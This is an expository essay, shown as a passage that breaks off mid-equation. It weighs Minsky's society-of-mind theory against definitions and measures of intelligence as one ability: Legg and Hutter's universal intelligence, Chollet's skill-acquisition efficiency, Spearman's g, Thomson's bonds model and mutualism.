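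In *B-Brains*, Minsky divides a brain into an A-brain, which is connected to the outside world, and a *B-brain*, which is connected only to the A-brain and supervises it. The B-brain can detect that the A-brain is repeating itself and stop it, or that the A-brain is deep in details and move it to a higher level. It doesn't need to represent what the A-brain is working on, much as a management consultant can help a firm without knowing its trade.

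The B-brain can also mistake useful repetition, such as adding up a long column of numbers, for a pointless loop. It may then interfere, and Minsky suggests that the person would complain of being bored. If the A-brain and B-brain monitor each other too closely, the system may become unstable.

When two agencies conflict, Minsky's *noncompromise principle* is to ignore both and give control to a third. This can be better than averaging. In Joan's dilemma in the road, averaging running forward and running back would leave her standing still in front of the car. But the average of two conflicting estimates of a quantity such as distance is often better than either, so the principle is more convincing for choices than for measurements.

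Minsky also uses noncompromise to explain how children's minds develop. The psychologist Jean Piaget poured water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one while children watched. Younger children tend to say that there is now more water, and older ones that the amount is the same. Minsky proposes that the older child has acquired two new middle managers, which he calls Appearance and History. Appearance manages the agents that compare heights and widths. These agents now give conflicting results, which weakens Appearance, so History determines the child's answer that the amount is the same because nobody has added or removed any water.

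The general lesson is *Papert's principle*, that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing skills the child already has. Daily Papert's *Papert's Principle* reprints it from the book. The choice of which agents to group together is critical, and the principle does not explain how a child's brain makes it.

### Judging a distance

*The Emotion Machine* puts more weight on resourcefulness, the ability to switch methods when one fails. Minsky's most detailed example is a task that seems to need no thought at all, which is telling how far away something is. Minsky lists about ten kinds of clue:

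| Clue | How it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known size | A cup that looks as big as your outstretched hand is within reach | The object is unfamiliar or an unusual size |
| Relative size | If two things are about the same size, the one that looks smaller is farther away | One of them is a toy or a model |
| Overlap | The thing in front is closer | It gives an order but no distance |
| Shading, perspective and context | They show how surfaces lie in space | Context can make identical images seem different in size |
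| Height in the scene | On level ground, the thing that looks higher is farther away | The ground slopes |
| Texture and haze | Finer texture and more haze suggest distance | They are often missing |
| Two eyes | The two images differ more for near things | Quite a few people cannot compare the images |
| Motion | Nearer things seem to move faster | A distant object may really be moving fast |
| Focus | The lens of the eye changes shape for near things | It works only close up, and many people cannot focus |
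| Memory | You saw the thing there a moment ago | Somebody has moved it |

Minsky does not mention the failures for overlap and motion, but they are obvious. An imaginary student asks him why two or three methods would not be enough. He answers that people make hundreds of these judgments almost every waking minute, yet hardly ever fall downstairs or walk into doors. Although each method can fail in many ways, the methods seldom fail at the same time.

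Having several methods reduces error, and knowing which one to trust reduces it further. Suppose that a person has three ways of judging whether a cup is within reach, that each is wrong 100 times in 1,000, and that their errors are independent. A person who goes with the majority will be wrong 28 times in 1,000. One who can always tell which method to trust will be wrong only once in 1,000, when all three fail together. The real advantage is smaller because the errors are often not independent. Darkness, for example, spoils nearly all the visual clues at once.

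Minsky raises the question of trust himself, but the mechanism he describes next mainly explains how people switch so quickly between representations. He calls it a *panalogy*, from "parallel analogy". It links the matching parts of several representations of one thing, so people can switch between them without starting again. In *Common Sense*, Minsky (2005) uses the sentence "Charles gave Joan the book". Physically, a book moves from one hand to another. Socially, Charles may be generous or may want something. In terms of ownership, Joan now has permission to use the book. The same slots hold Charles, Joan and the book in each version, so a listener who finds that one reading makes no sense can move to another and keep everything already worked out.

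In *The Emotion Machine*, *critics* and *selectors* control when a person switches from one way of thinking to another. A critic detects that the present way of thinking is failing, or recognises what kind of problem has come up. A selector then turns on a different set of resources. Singh describes selectors as K-lines with a broader effect, since each one can change a person's representations, goals, knowledge and strategies all at once. For example, after someone has failed five times to prove a theorem directly, a critic might detect the repetition and a selector might turn on the search for a similar theorem. Minsky treated emotional states in the same way, describing anger as a state in which some resources are turned on and others are turned off.

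The list of distance clues is good evidence that one simple ability can depend on many mechanisms, and readers can check most of the list by closing one eye or looking at a hazy hill. Panalogies, critics and selectors are conjectures about how the brain manages such variety. Minsky himself wrote that he *suspected* the brain used machinery of this kind.

### The manager

In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, Minsky writes that mindless agents produce true intelligence when we join them "in certain very special ways". If intelligence depends on how the agents are joined, perhaps whatever manages them is the general faculty under another name.

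Minsky's main reply is that no part of the brain can manage everything. Closer to Truth's *Minsky’s Society of Mind* quotes him as saying that too much happens in the brain for one part to know about all the others, and that "there's no place that knows everything". Appearance and History each manage a few agents, and a critic may respond to only one kind of failure. A manager also does not need to be cleverer than the parts it manages. Detecting that a process has repeated itself is far easier than solving the problem it got stuck on, and any competent programmer can write a loop detector.

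This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the manager must be intelligent. It is less effective against someone who thinks only that the manager is *general*, meaning that the same machinery helps with nearly every task. A B-brain that stops pointless repetition would help with chess, cookery and tax returns because its operation doesn't depend on the A-brain's task. Minsky's theory also includes a few short-term memories that, as Singh describes them, reach most of the brain's agencies and can hold descriptions of almost anything. And if Papert's principle is right, better administration is one of the main differences between more and less capable minds.

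Suppose these widely used parts work better in some people than in others. Those people would tend to do better at almost everything, and we would naturally say they had more of some general ability. Yet no single part would produce their performances, and a theorist could still explain the whole system without a homunculus. The society of mind therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that the mind has no intelligent part than to the claim that people have no general ability.

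Minsky could answer that most managerial knowledge is local. Knowing when to distrust a hazy view of a hill does not help anyone decide when to abandon a line of proof. If nearly all managerial knowledge is like this, the general part may be small. His theory does not specify how large it is, and we could find out only by measuring people or machines. He did see that dividing the mind further would not remove the problem. In a note to *Knowledge needs Multiple Representations*, he considers giving each realm of thought its own nearly separate sub-brain, and remarks that similar questions would then come up at a higher level.

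### Reviews and working systems

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of *The Society of Mind* in 1991, with a response from Minsky. A catalogue entry for the book, titled *The society of mind*, lists two of the reviews, by Matthew Ginsberg and George Reeke. *Contemplating Minds* (Clancey, Smoliar and Stefik, 1994) collects essays from the journal's review column and places Minsky's theory among the competing theories of mind they cover.

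Michael Dyer's review addressed the practical problem of building frames from networks of simple connected units. According to Singh, Dyer presented several alternatives to Minsky's scheme, including one from his own research. In his response, Minsky explained that he had reused the words "agent" and "agency" because English has no standard way to distinguish what a process does, seen from outside, from how its parts produce that behaviour. He also proposed a fuller account of how agencies with different internal representations could communicate. The sending agency would rebuild its idea step by step and emit a signal for each step, and the receiving agency would use the signals to build its own version. This account filled a gap in the theory, but it was another untested design.

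Twelve years later, Singh found few attempts to build much of the theory, though researchers had built pieces of it. Pattie Maes built a planning system from a network of agents, directly inspired by the book. Robert Hearn used several of Minsky's elements to control a simulated robot, then wrote a programming language based on K-lines. The K-line theory also led to a method in which a program stores the whole search that solved one problem, including dead ends, and replays it on a new one. Erik Mueller's ThoughtTreasure used a wide variety of commonsense knowledge to understand children's stories. These systems show that individual mechanisms can work in a computer, but none tested whether a large society of such mechanisms becomes generally capable.

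*Blackboard systems*, in which several programs with different methods read from and write to a shared workspace, came closest to testing coordination. Researchers had serious trouble controlling these systems, even though they were small by Minsky's standards. Nobody had built one with hundreds of agents, let alone thousands or millions. Singh thought they lacked managerial knowledge about which kinds of knowledge to apply when. He may have been right, but coordination was the part of the theory that most needed a demonstration, and it had not been demonstrated.

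Singh attributed the neglect to Minsky being ahead of his time, because few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s could think comfortably about vision, language, learning and reasoning together. He also attributed it to the way Minsky scattered the mechanical details through a book of short essays and left many of them for others to fill in. A theory in that form is as hard to disprove as it is to build.

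Newell's rival theory, Soar, did much better in this respect. In 1962 Newell had written that a problem-solver should be "a single personality", wandering over its goals like an explorer. Soar is meant to explain human intelligence with a small set of basic mechanisms, and it has had a series of working versions. Minsky reviewed Soar in 1993 and noticed that it had much in common with his own theory. Soar stores the results of its problem-solving much as K-lines do, and when it gets stuck it switches to a new way of framing the problem, much as Minsky's managers bring in new agents. Singh adds that one could build a society of varied agents on top of Soar, although its users typically do not. A mind could therefore have a few uniform mechanisms at one level and many different agents at the level above.

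## The case that intelligence is one ability, however many mechanisms produce it

Someone could accept everything Minsky wrote about agents, frames and critics and still believe that intelligence is one ability. An ability is something a system can do, and two systems can do the same thing in different ways. So Minsky's opponents can defend their view without finding one part of the brain that does all the thinking, but they must define the ability clearly enough for it to make sense to ask how much of it a person, an animal or a machine has.

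Legg and Hutter made the most ambitious attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had distilled their collection of definitions into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned it into an equation meant to apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. Psychologists can write one test for children and another for adults, but separate tests don't help us compare things that differ completely in their senses, speed and surroundings.

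### A score across every environment

The equation involves an agent and an environment. "Agent" here means anything that chooses actions, such as a whole person or program, whereas Minsky used the word for the small parts of a mind. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

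Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Two fair coins show one head half the time, and zero or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess. They think one can describe almost any game, puzzle or test this way with a little imagination.

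An agent's score in a single environment is the total reward it can expect there. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum of those scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
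- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen standard computer, called the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the correct answer on intelligence tests, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Similarly, the weights ensure that an agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average.

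For example, suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits, and the third was chess. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A mediocre all-rounder that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler environments, and nothing at chess, would score about 0.19. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

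The result is a single number because the weights fix in advance how much success in one environment makes up for failure in another. The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score falls between 0 and 1, and any two agents can be compared on the same scale. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore offer the equation as a definition, which a practical test could only approximate by sampling environments. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern, which is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

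The equation doesn't refer to the agent's internal workings. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and he thought it clearly would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that if a machine can solve a huge range of problems in a wide variety of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. By their definition, a society of a million mindless parts is just as intelligent as a single program that earns the same rewards.

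### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet thinks that skill alone is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can raise it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying a vast amount of training data. He describes a program that stores situations with the right action for each and, in any new situation, takes the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could do well at any video game, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything unlike its data.

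His own measure is the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out some technicalities, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the share of the information needed for a solution that the system had at the start. *Experience* is the relevant new information it received while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that neither the training nor the system's initial state supplies. It is zero if the simplest program that performs perfectly in training also performs well enough in the final test. Chollet multiplies each task's contribution by the value people place on the task, then averages over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls the system's scope.

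Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and both started with 0.2 of the information a solution needs. The first needed another 0.2 from experience, and the second needed 0.6. If we divide skill by each system's total, 0.4 and 0.8, the first system is twice as intelligent as the second on this task.

Block's machine would score very high on Legg and Hutter's measure, provided its table covered enough environments. It would score close to zero on Chollet's, because all its answers were there from the start and it never had to generalise. This conflict between two careful definitions of the one ability is less damaging than it sounds, because such a table could never exist. The two measures agree about more realistic cases such as Deep Blue, which scores low on both. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, since an agent that takes a long time to work out its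 environment misses rewards. Still, doing well and learning efficiently are different abilities, and anyone who says that intelligence is one thing has to choose between them or explain how they combine.

Chollet also disputes two old pictures of the human mind. One, which he associates with Minsky, is a collection of programs, and the other is a blank slate that can learn anything from experience. He thinks the first cannot be right because people acquire most of their skills during their lives, including many that played no part in human evolution, such as playing the piano and solving linear algebra problems.

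The second is wrong because people are born with assumptions about the world. Chollet draws on a theory in developmental psychology that infants expect objects to hold together and not to vanish, expect some things to pursue goals, and have a basic grasp of small numbers and of space. These assumptions make human learning efficient, because nobody can learn from data without assuming something about it. They also leave gaps in what people can do. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest one. They can fit shapes together well in two dimensions and less well in three, and are effectively helpless in four.

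If Chollet is right, the human mind has a general ability to learn, which comes partly from its many specialised mechanisms. Minsky could accept much of this, but he could not accept that a general ability must come from a general part, an inference Chollet does not make.

### Power and fitness

Engines show how one property can have many mechanisms. A petrol engine burns fuel in cylinders, a steam engine boils water, and an electric motor uses magnetic forces. They share hardly any working parts. But power is the rate of doing work, so if each delivers 100 kilowatts, each can lift a one-tonne load at about ten metres per second, ignoring losses. Someone who knows the power can predict this without knowing what kind of engine it is. The differences between the engines' parts therefore don't show that "power" names a collection of different things.

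Intelligence could likewise be a single property of what a system can do, even if the mechanisms behind it are numerous and differ from one system to another. If so, Minsky's claim that many mechanisms produce intelligence does not establish that the word names no single thing. He would also need the premise that a word names one thing only if a single mechanism or cause produces that thing.

Minsky seems to rely on that premise in the 2005 draft, where he says we fill the word "consciousness" with far more than could have one common cause. But the power of a steam engine and the power of an electric motor have no common cause either. The premise also fits badly with his own theory. He listed about ten kinds of clue that people use to judge distance, and he never suggested that "judging distance" therefore names nothing. His term "agency" describes a group of agents by what it can accomplish.

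Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, give a more general reason for not identifying intelligence with a mechanism. They regard it as a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. A student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen because she has such a disposition. Mechanisms differ if their parts are organised differently, so if intelligence were a mechanism, two people with differently organised brains would have different intelligences for that reason alone. We do not normally think so, and we also allow that an animal and a person might be equally intelligent at a particular task.

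Someone who thinks intelligence is a mechanism could reply that it is an abstract outline of one, which very different brains might share. Barack and Jaegle answer that an outline that omits most details may be no different from a disposition, and that two systems could behave equally intelligently while fitting different outlines. This seems right. Someone might still discover an outline that every intelligent system shares, but the one-ability view does not depend on it.

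The view that intelligence is one ability does not require a single mechanism behind it. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast pluralists, who think that there are many intelligences with no common measure, with realists, who hold that a single, universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system. Minsky's case for many mechanisms is an argument against that kind of realism. Someone who thinks intelligence is like engine power, a single property that different mechanisms can produce, can accept his account of the mechanisms and disagree only with his claim that intelligence is not one ability.

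Treating intelligence as a property rather than a process limits what the word can explain. Saying that an engine can lift a load because it has 100 kilowatts of power helps us predict what else the engine can do, but does not explain how it works. Similarly, saying that Joan solved a problem because she is intelligent does not explain how she solved it. Minsky mainly wanted to stop people from treating the word as an explanation, and the argument that intelligence is one ability does not weaken his case on that point.

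The comparison with power may be too favourable, though. We can compare an engine that lifts with one that turns a wheel because both do work, and work has a unit. Chollet prefers to compare intelligence with physical fitness. To measure fitness, we would have people sprint, run a marathon, swim, do sit-ups and throw basketballs. He expects the results would correlate, so we could reasonably call one person fitter than another. But fitness does not reduce to any one factor, such as muscle mass, and someone has to decide how much a marathon counts against a sprint. Fitness also does not extend to every physical task, since even the fittest person could not survive on Venus.

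The argument from engines shows that many mechanisms can produce one property, but not that intelligence is such a property. If intelligence is more like fitness than like an engine's power, some of its unity may come from how the test was designed.

### Whether the unity comes from the measure

Barack and Jaegle compare a specialist, which succeeds completely at task I and fails completely at task II, with an agent that is half successful at both. If the tasks count equally, the two have the same overall score. If task I counts for 60 per cent, the specialist leads by 0.6 to 0.5, and if it counts for 40 per cent, the specialist trails by 0.4 to 0.5. The ranking depends on the weights, even though the agents stay the same. Barack and Jaegle conclude that an overall score defines one more particular task, doing well on that evaluation, and does not measure a general ability at all.

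Legg and Hutter base each environment's weight on its complexity rather than on taste. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment. That length depends on the reference machine, so complexity is less objective than it looks. For example, a computer could simulate the chess environment whenever a program begins with 0, and otherwise ignore the first digit and behave like the original machine. On this computer, chess takes only one bit and everything else takes one bit more than before. In the three-environment example, the chess specialist's score rises from 0.001 to 0.5 and the all-rounder's falls from 0.19 to about 0.09, so the specialist now ranks higher.

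Legg and Hutter know that the choice of reference machine can alter the ranking. They suggest allowing only simple machines, which would exclude one with chess built in, and they expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. Their suggestion is reasonable, but requiring a simple machine is still somebody's decision about the measure, and it leaves room for disagreement about close cases.

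If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it ranks higher whatever positive weights we give the environments. The weights affect the ranking only when each agent does better than the other in some environments. So how much a single score reflects the agents, rather than the weights we chose, depends on whether their abilities tend to rise and fall together.

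The No Free Lunch theorem states that any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem has equal weight. Some critics have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it weights problems unequally. But this means the measure depends heavily on its weights, since with equal weights a brilliant agent would do no better overall than one that guesses.

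Someone who believes in a single ability could argue that some problems arise more often than others. Chollet points out that our universe has particular physical laws and so presents only a special selection of the possible problems. If we weighted problems by how often they arise, the weights would reflect the world rather than anybody's preferences. This is a better defence than the appeal to program length, but we would still have to decide whose problems to count.

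Oldenburg and colleagues discuss desert ants, which find their way home across almost featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions they have travelled. This works well in the desert but would fail badly in a forest, where an animal does better to remember landmarks. Realists say that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a path, only in different ways. Pluralists reply that this problem exists only in a human observer's description. This reply seems too strong, because an ant that fails to get home dies whether or not anyone describes its task. But the example does show that the problems ants face most often are quite unlike those people face most often.

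Chollet accepts that the value of one range of tasks over another is entirely subjective, so he rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale. He would measure AI systems against the range of tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter themselves suspect that people might not do especially well on their scale, because so much of the human brain deals with information from the human senses. A scale on which fairly simple learning programs might beat people could be interesting, but it would measure something different from what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

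Barack and Jaegle take the argument further and deny that an agent on its own has any intelligence. They imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease who can still reach a museum in Manhattan, slowly, because the streets form a grid. With a notebook of directions he gets there much more reliably. If he loses his phone on a walk in the woods, he can only wander. They conclude that the disposition to find the way belongs to the man together with the notebook or the streets, and that comparing agents across different contexts makes no sense. In another example, a master Stone Age toolmaker makes far fewer and worse tools than a half-attentive button-pusher in an automated factory in the year 3000, yet it would be odd to conclude that the button-pusher is more intelligent.

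These examples are good evidence that results depend on circumstances, but not that the ability belongs to the circumstances. A petrol engine produces no power without air, yet engineers still attribute the power to the engine. Barack and Jaegle raise this objection themselves, using the example of a plant that cannot make oxygen without carbon dioxide, and they call the problem profound. They answer it by excluding from the system anything needed for all kinds of task, such as breathing, and including whatever helps only with some. They do not claim that this rule always separates the system from its circumstances correctly.

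They also allow researchers to compare agents on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed context, much as engineers state the speed at which an engine reaches its maximum power. The objections establish that a claim about how intelligent something is remains incomplete until somebody specifies the tasks and the conditions. That rules out an absolute scale on which every possible mind has a place, but a more modest version of the one-ability view remains fairly defensible.

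### Dropping, splitting or keeping the word

Suppose Minsky is right about the mechanisms, and his opponents are right that this does not settle what the word "intelligence" names. Researchers still have to decide what to do with the word. Philosophers have argued over similar cases. *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds* (Taylor, 2018) describes a heated debate about which mental faculties are *natural kinds*, meaning groupings that exist in nature and not only in our classifications. Emotions and concepts are two of the main examples.

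Some philosophers would drop such words from science. Paul Griffiths argued in *What Emotions Really Are* (1997) that fast, automatic reactions, such as fear at a sudden threat, have little in common with complicated states such as guilt and jealousy, so discoveries about one group do not carry over to the other. He thought psychologists would do better without a general category of emotion. Edouard Machery made a similar case in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). A person's knowledge of dogs may include a summary of what dogs are typically like, memories of particular dogs, and beliefs about why dogs behave as they do. Machery held that these differ so much that psychologists should stop using "concept" to cover them all.

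A similar case against "intelligence" is easy to make. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, admits that it is attractive, since researchers have studied intelligence for at least a century and still struggle to say what they are studying. Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, considers whether intelligence might be a *cluster*, a set of properties that regularly occur together because something keeps them together. He prefers this view to treating intelligence as one inherited quantity with a hidden essence, but he finds problems with it too, and concludes that we need not treat intelligence as a kind in any sense. His conclusion is milder than Griffiths's, because people can keep using a word that does not name a kind.

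Another possibility is to split the word and study the parts under their own names, as Sloman advised for consciousness, with Minsky's endorsement. The disagreement over Block's machine suggests a first split for intelligence. We could use one word for how much a system can already do and another for how efficiently it learns, and stop asking which is real intelligence. Splitting works best when the parts are easy to tell apart. It is less attractive if they constantly depend on one another, as the ability to learn depends on what a person already knows.

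Coelho Mollo would keep the word "intelligence" and define it by behaviour. In his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, appropriate in many different circumstances, responsive to new or uncertain ones, directed at goals, and shaped by past experience. He leaves mechanism out of the definition because he thinks it very plausible that many different mechanisms can produce such behaviour, and he does not want to rule this out before anyone has investigated. He does not claim that these features are the essence of intelligence. He expects borderline cases, and says a word can be useful in science without naming a natural kind.

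Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if any strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligence, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Coelho Mollo avoids this by requiring intelligent behaviour to be flexible and general enough to pass a threshold. A bacterium or a plant may process information, which is enough for cognition on some theories, but it is not intelligent unless it passes that threshold. A chess computer that makes excellent moves may be rational within its narrow domain, but it is not intelligent. The threshold is vague, and he would set it wherever it is most useful to researchers. That is acceptable for a working term, but it means he has described a useful category rather than discovered a single quantity.

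These proposals rest on different views of what a scientific word is for. Griffiths and Machery expect it to group things that have so much in common beneath the surface that studying some of them teaches us about the rest. If Minsky is right about the variety of mechanisms, "intelligence" probably fails that test. Coelho Mollo asks only that the word help researchers to organise, measure and explain a distinctive range of behaviour. "Power" would fail the stricter test and pass the looser one, and nobody wants to remove it from engineering. The looser test therefore seems fairer for a word that describes what systems can do.

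A word can fail the looser test too. "Power" is useful because an engine that can lift a heavy load can also be expected to pull a heavy train, given suitable gears. "Intelligence" is useful in the same way only if success at some hard problems predicts success at others that nobody has yet tried. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that when an AI system does extremely well on one type of task, such as an IQ test, we cannot assume it has broader abilities. If success does carry over widely, researchers have good reason to keep the word. If it carries over only within certain groups of tasks, they would do better to split the word along those lines, and if it hardly carries over at all, they could drop the word and lose little.

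## What correlated test scores show about human intelligence

Psychologists have compared people's scores on different mental tests for more than a century. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. This is the best-known evidence that human intelligence is a single faculty.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He began with the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire. Each child judged which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. Spearman made the differences smaller until the child got only about eight answers in ten right. He also had the children ranked for cleverness in school, and asked the oldest girl to rank the others for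 common sense outside it.

He then tested how well boys at an expensive preparatory school could tell tones apart and compared the results with their examination ranks, adjusted for age, and with a ranking of their musical ability.

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose five pupils stand −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 places from the middle of the class in Latin and, in the same order, −1, −2, 1, 0 and 2 places from the middle in music. Multiplying each pupil's two numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. The squares of each set add up to 10, so the correlation is 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8.

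Spearman found these correlations at the preparatory school:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All of the correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. The figures for pitch come from only 22 boys, but the pattern has replicated very well with other tests and populations.

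Spearman also noticed that Classics has the highest correlations with the other subjects in the table, and that French generally comes next. He concluded that dissimilar subjects correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He declined to discuss what this function was, and the words in brackets allow for more than one.

### How to extract a general factor

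Psychologists summarise a table like Spearman's with a *general factor*, or g, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the shared variation in a set of test scores. A simple way to calculate one is to find the *first principal component*. The researcher puts all the tests on the same scale, so that each has a variance of 1, and looks for the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or anyone could increase the variance by using bigger weights.)

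In Spearman's table of six tests, the first component has a variance of about 4.1 out of a total of 6, or 68 per cent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 per cent as typical for human tests, then applies the same statistics to AI models. *Factor analysis*, which Spearman pioneered, differs from component analysis mainly in separating what the tests share from what is specific to each one. A test's correlation with the general factor is called its *loading*.

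If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, the first component has a variance of 1 + (9 × 0.5) = 5.5, or 55 per cent of the total. If they all correlate at 0.3, it has 37 per cent. The component is therefore a summary of the correlations. Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out in *What Is IQ?* that a general factor, g, follows mathematically whenever all the correlations are positive. Saying that the tests correlate because of g, without saying what g is, restates the finding in more technical language. They call this an illusion of explanation, which is very close to Minsky's complaint about suitcase words.

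### Thomson's counter-model

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson saw as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general factor. He began with dice experiments and, over the next few decades, developed a model in which test scores correlate even though the mind has no general faculty.

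Suppose that a mind contains N small mechanisms, which Thomson called *bonds*. They vary from person to person, and having a good one tells us nothing about the quality of the others. Each test draws on some of the bonds at random, and a person's score is the sum of what those bonds contribute. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the calculation, which goes as follows:

- Test 1 draws on a proportion p1 of the bonds and test 2 on a proportion p2, so they use p1N and p2N bonds.
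- Because the draws are random, we expect the tests to share p1p2N bonds.
- If each bond's contribution has a variance of 1, the scores have variances of p1N and p2N. Only the shared bonds make the scores vary together, so their covariance is p1p2N.
- The expected correlation is p1p2N / √(p1N × p2N) = √(p1p2).

With 1,000 bonds and p = 0.5 for both tests, each test uses 500 bonds and they share about 250, so the correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. If one test uses 800 bonds and the other 200, they share about 160, and the correlation is 160/400 = 0.4. If ten tests each use half the bonds, every correlation is about 0.5 and the first component accounts for 55 per cent of the variance. That figure is well within the usual range for human tests, even though the model contains no general faculty.

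Thomson's model also passes Spearman's test for a single factor. If one factor produces all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. For any four tests, r13 × r24 should therefore equal r14 × r23, where r13 is the correlation between tests 1 and 3. In Spearman's table, Classics with pitch times English with music is 0.66 × 0.51 = 0.337, and Classics with music times English with pitch is 0.63 × 0.54 = 0.340. Thomson's formula also makes the two products equal, since both are √(p1p2p3p4). *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) calls the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they describe the brain's workings very differently.

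Thomson's model proves that a large general factor can arise without a general faculty. It does not rule one out, because a single faculty with a loading of 0.71 on every test would also produce correlations of 0.5. Thomson conceded in his obituary of Spearman that there probably was a general factor.

Tredoux objects that Thomson only broke g into pieces. Any bond can help with any test, so each bond is already a small general ability, and the model replaces one g with "a gaggle of little gs". The objection has some merit. Suppose that each of the 1,000 bonds has an even chance of being good. The average person will have 500 good bonds, and someone near the top 2 per cent will have about 532. That total correlates at 0.71 with every test, so it is a general ability in the way that power is a general property of engines. But two people with 532 good bonds may have quite different ones, and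 nothing in either person's mind acts as a general faculty. The objection supports the view that intelligence is one ability, but not the view that one mechanism produces it.

Tredoux also asks how a mind would divide a problem into parts small enough for Thomson's bonds to handle and then combine the partial solutions. Thomson had no answer, and Minsky spent much of *The Society of Mind* on the question.

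Minsky's agents are also less versatile than Thomson's bonds. For example, an agent that grasps blocks would be of little use on a Latin test. If two tests drew on separate sets of independent mechanisms, their correlation would be zero. The positive manifold is therefore good evidence against a mind made only of separate, unconnected mechanisms. Either different tasks share some mechanisms, the mechanisms affect one another, or something else affects them all.

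The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised more specific objections to Thomson's model. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although one would expect them to use few bonds. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, whereas losing bonds at random should lower performance at everything. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, are unsure how robust these findings are. If the findings hold, they count against the idea that tests draw bonds at random from one pool, but the finding about brain damage fits a mind of specialised mechanisms rather well.

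### Abilities that help one another

Test scores can also correlate because abilities help one another grow. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues compare a mind to a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also tended to have more plants and more kinds of fish, a general factor would summarise the measurements. But biologists would not need to infer a hidden "lake quality", because the plants, fish and water affect one another.

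Their theory, *mutualism*, adapts an equation that biologists use for populations of animals:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summing over every other process j

- xᵢ is the present level of a mental process, such as memory or reasoning.
- aᵢ is how fast it grows.
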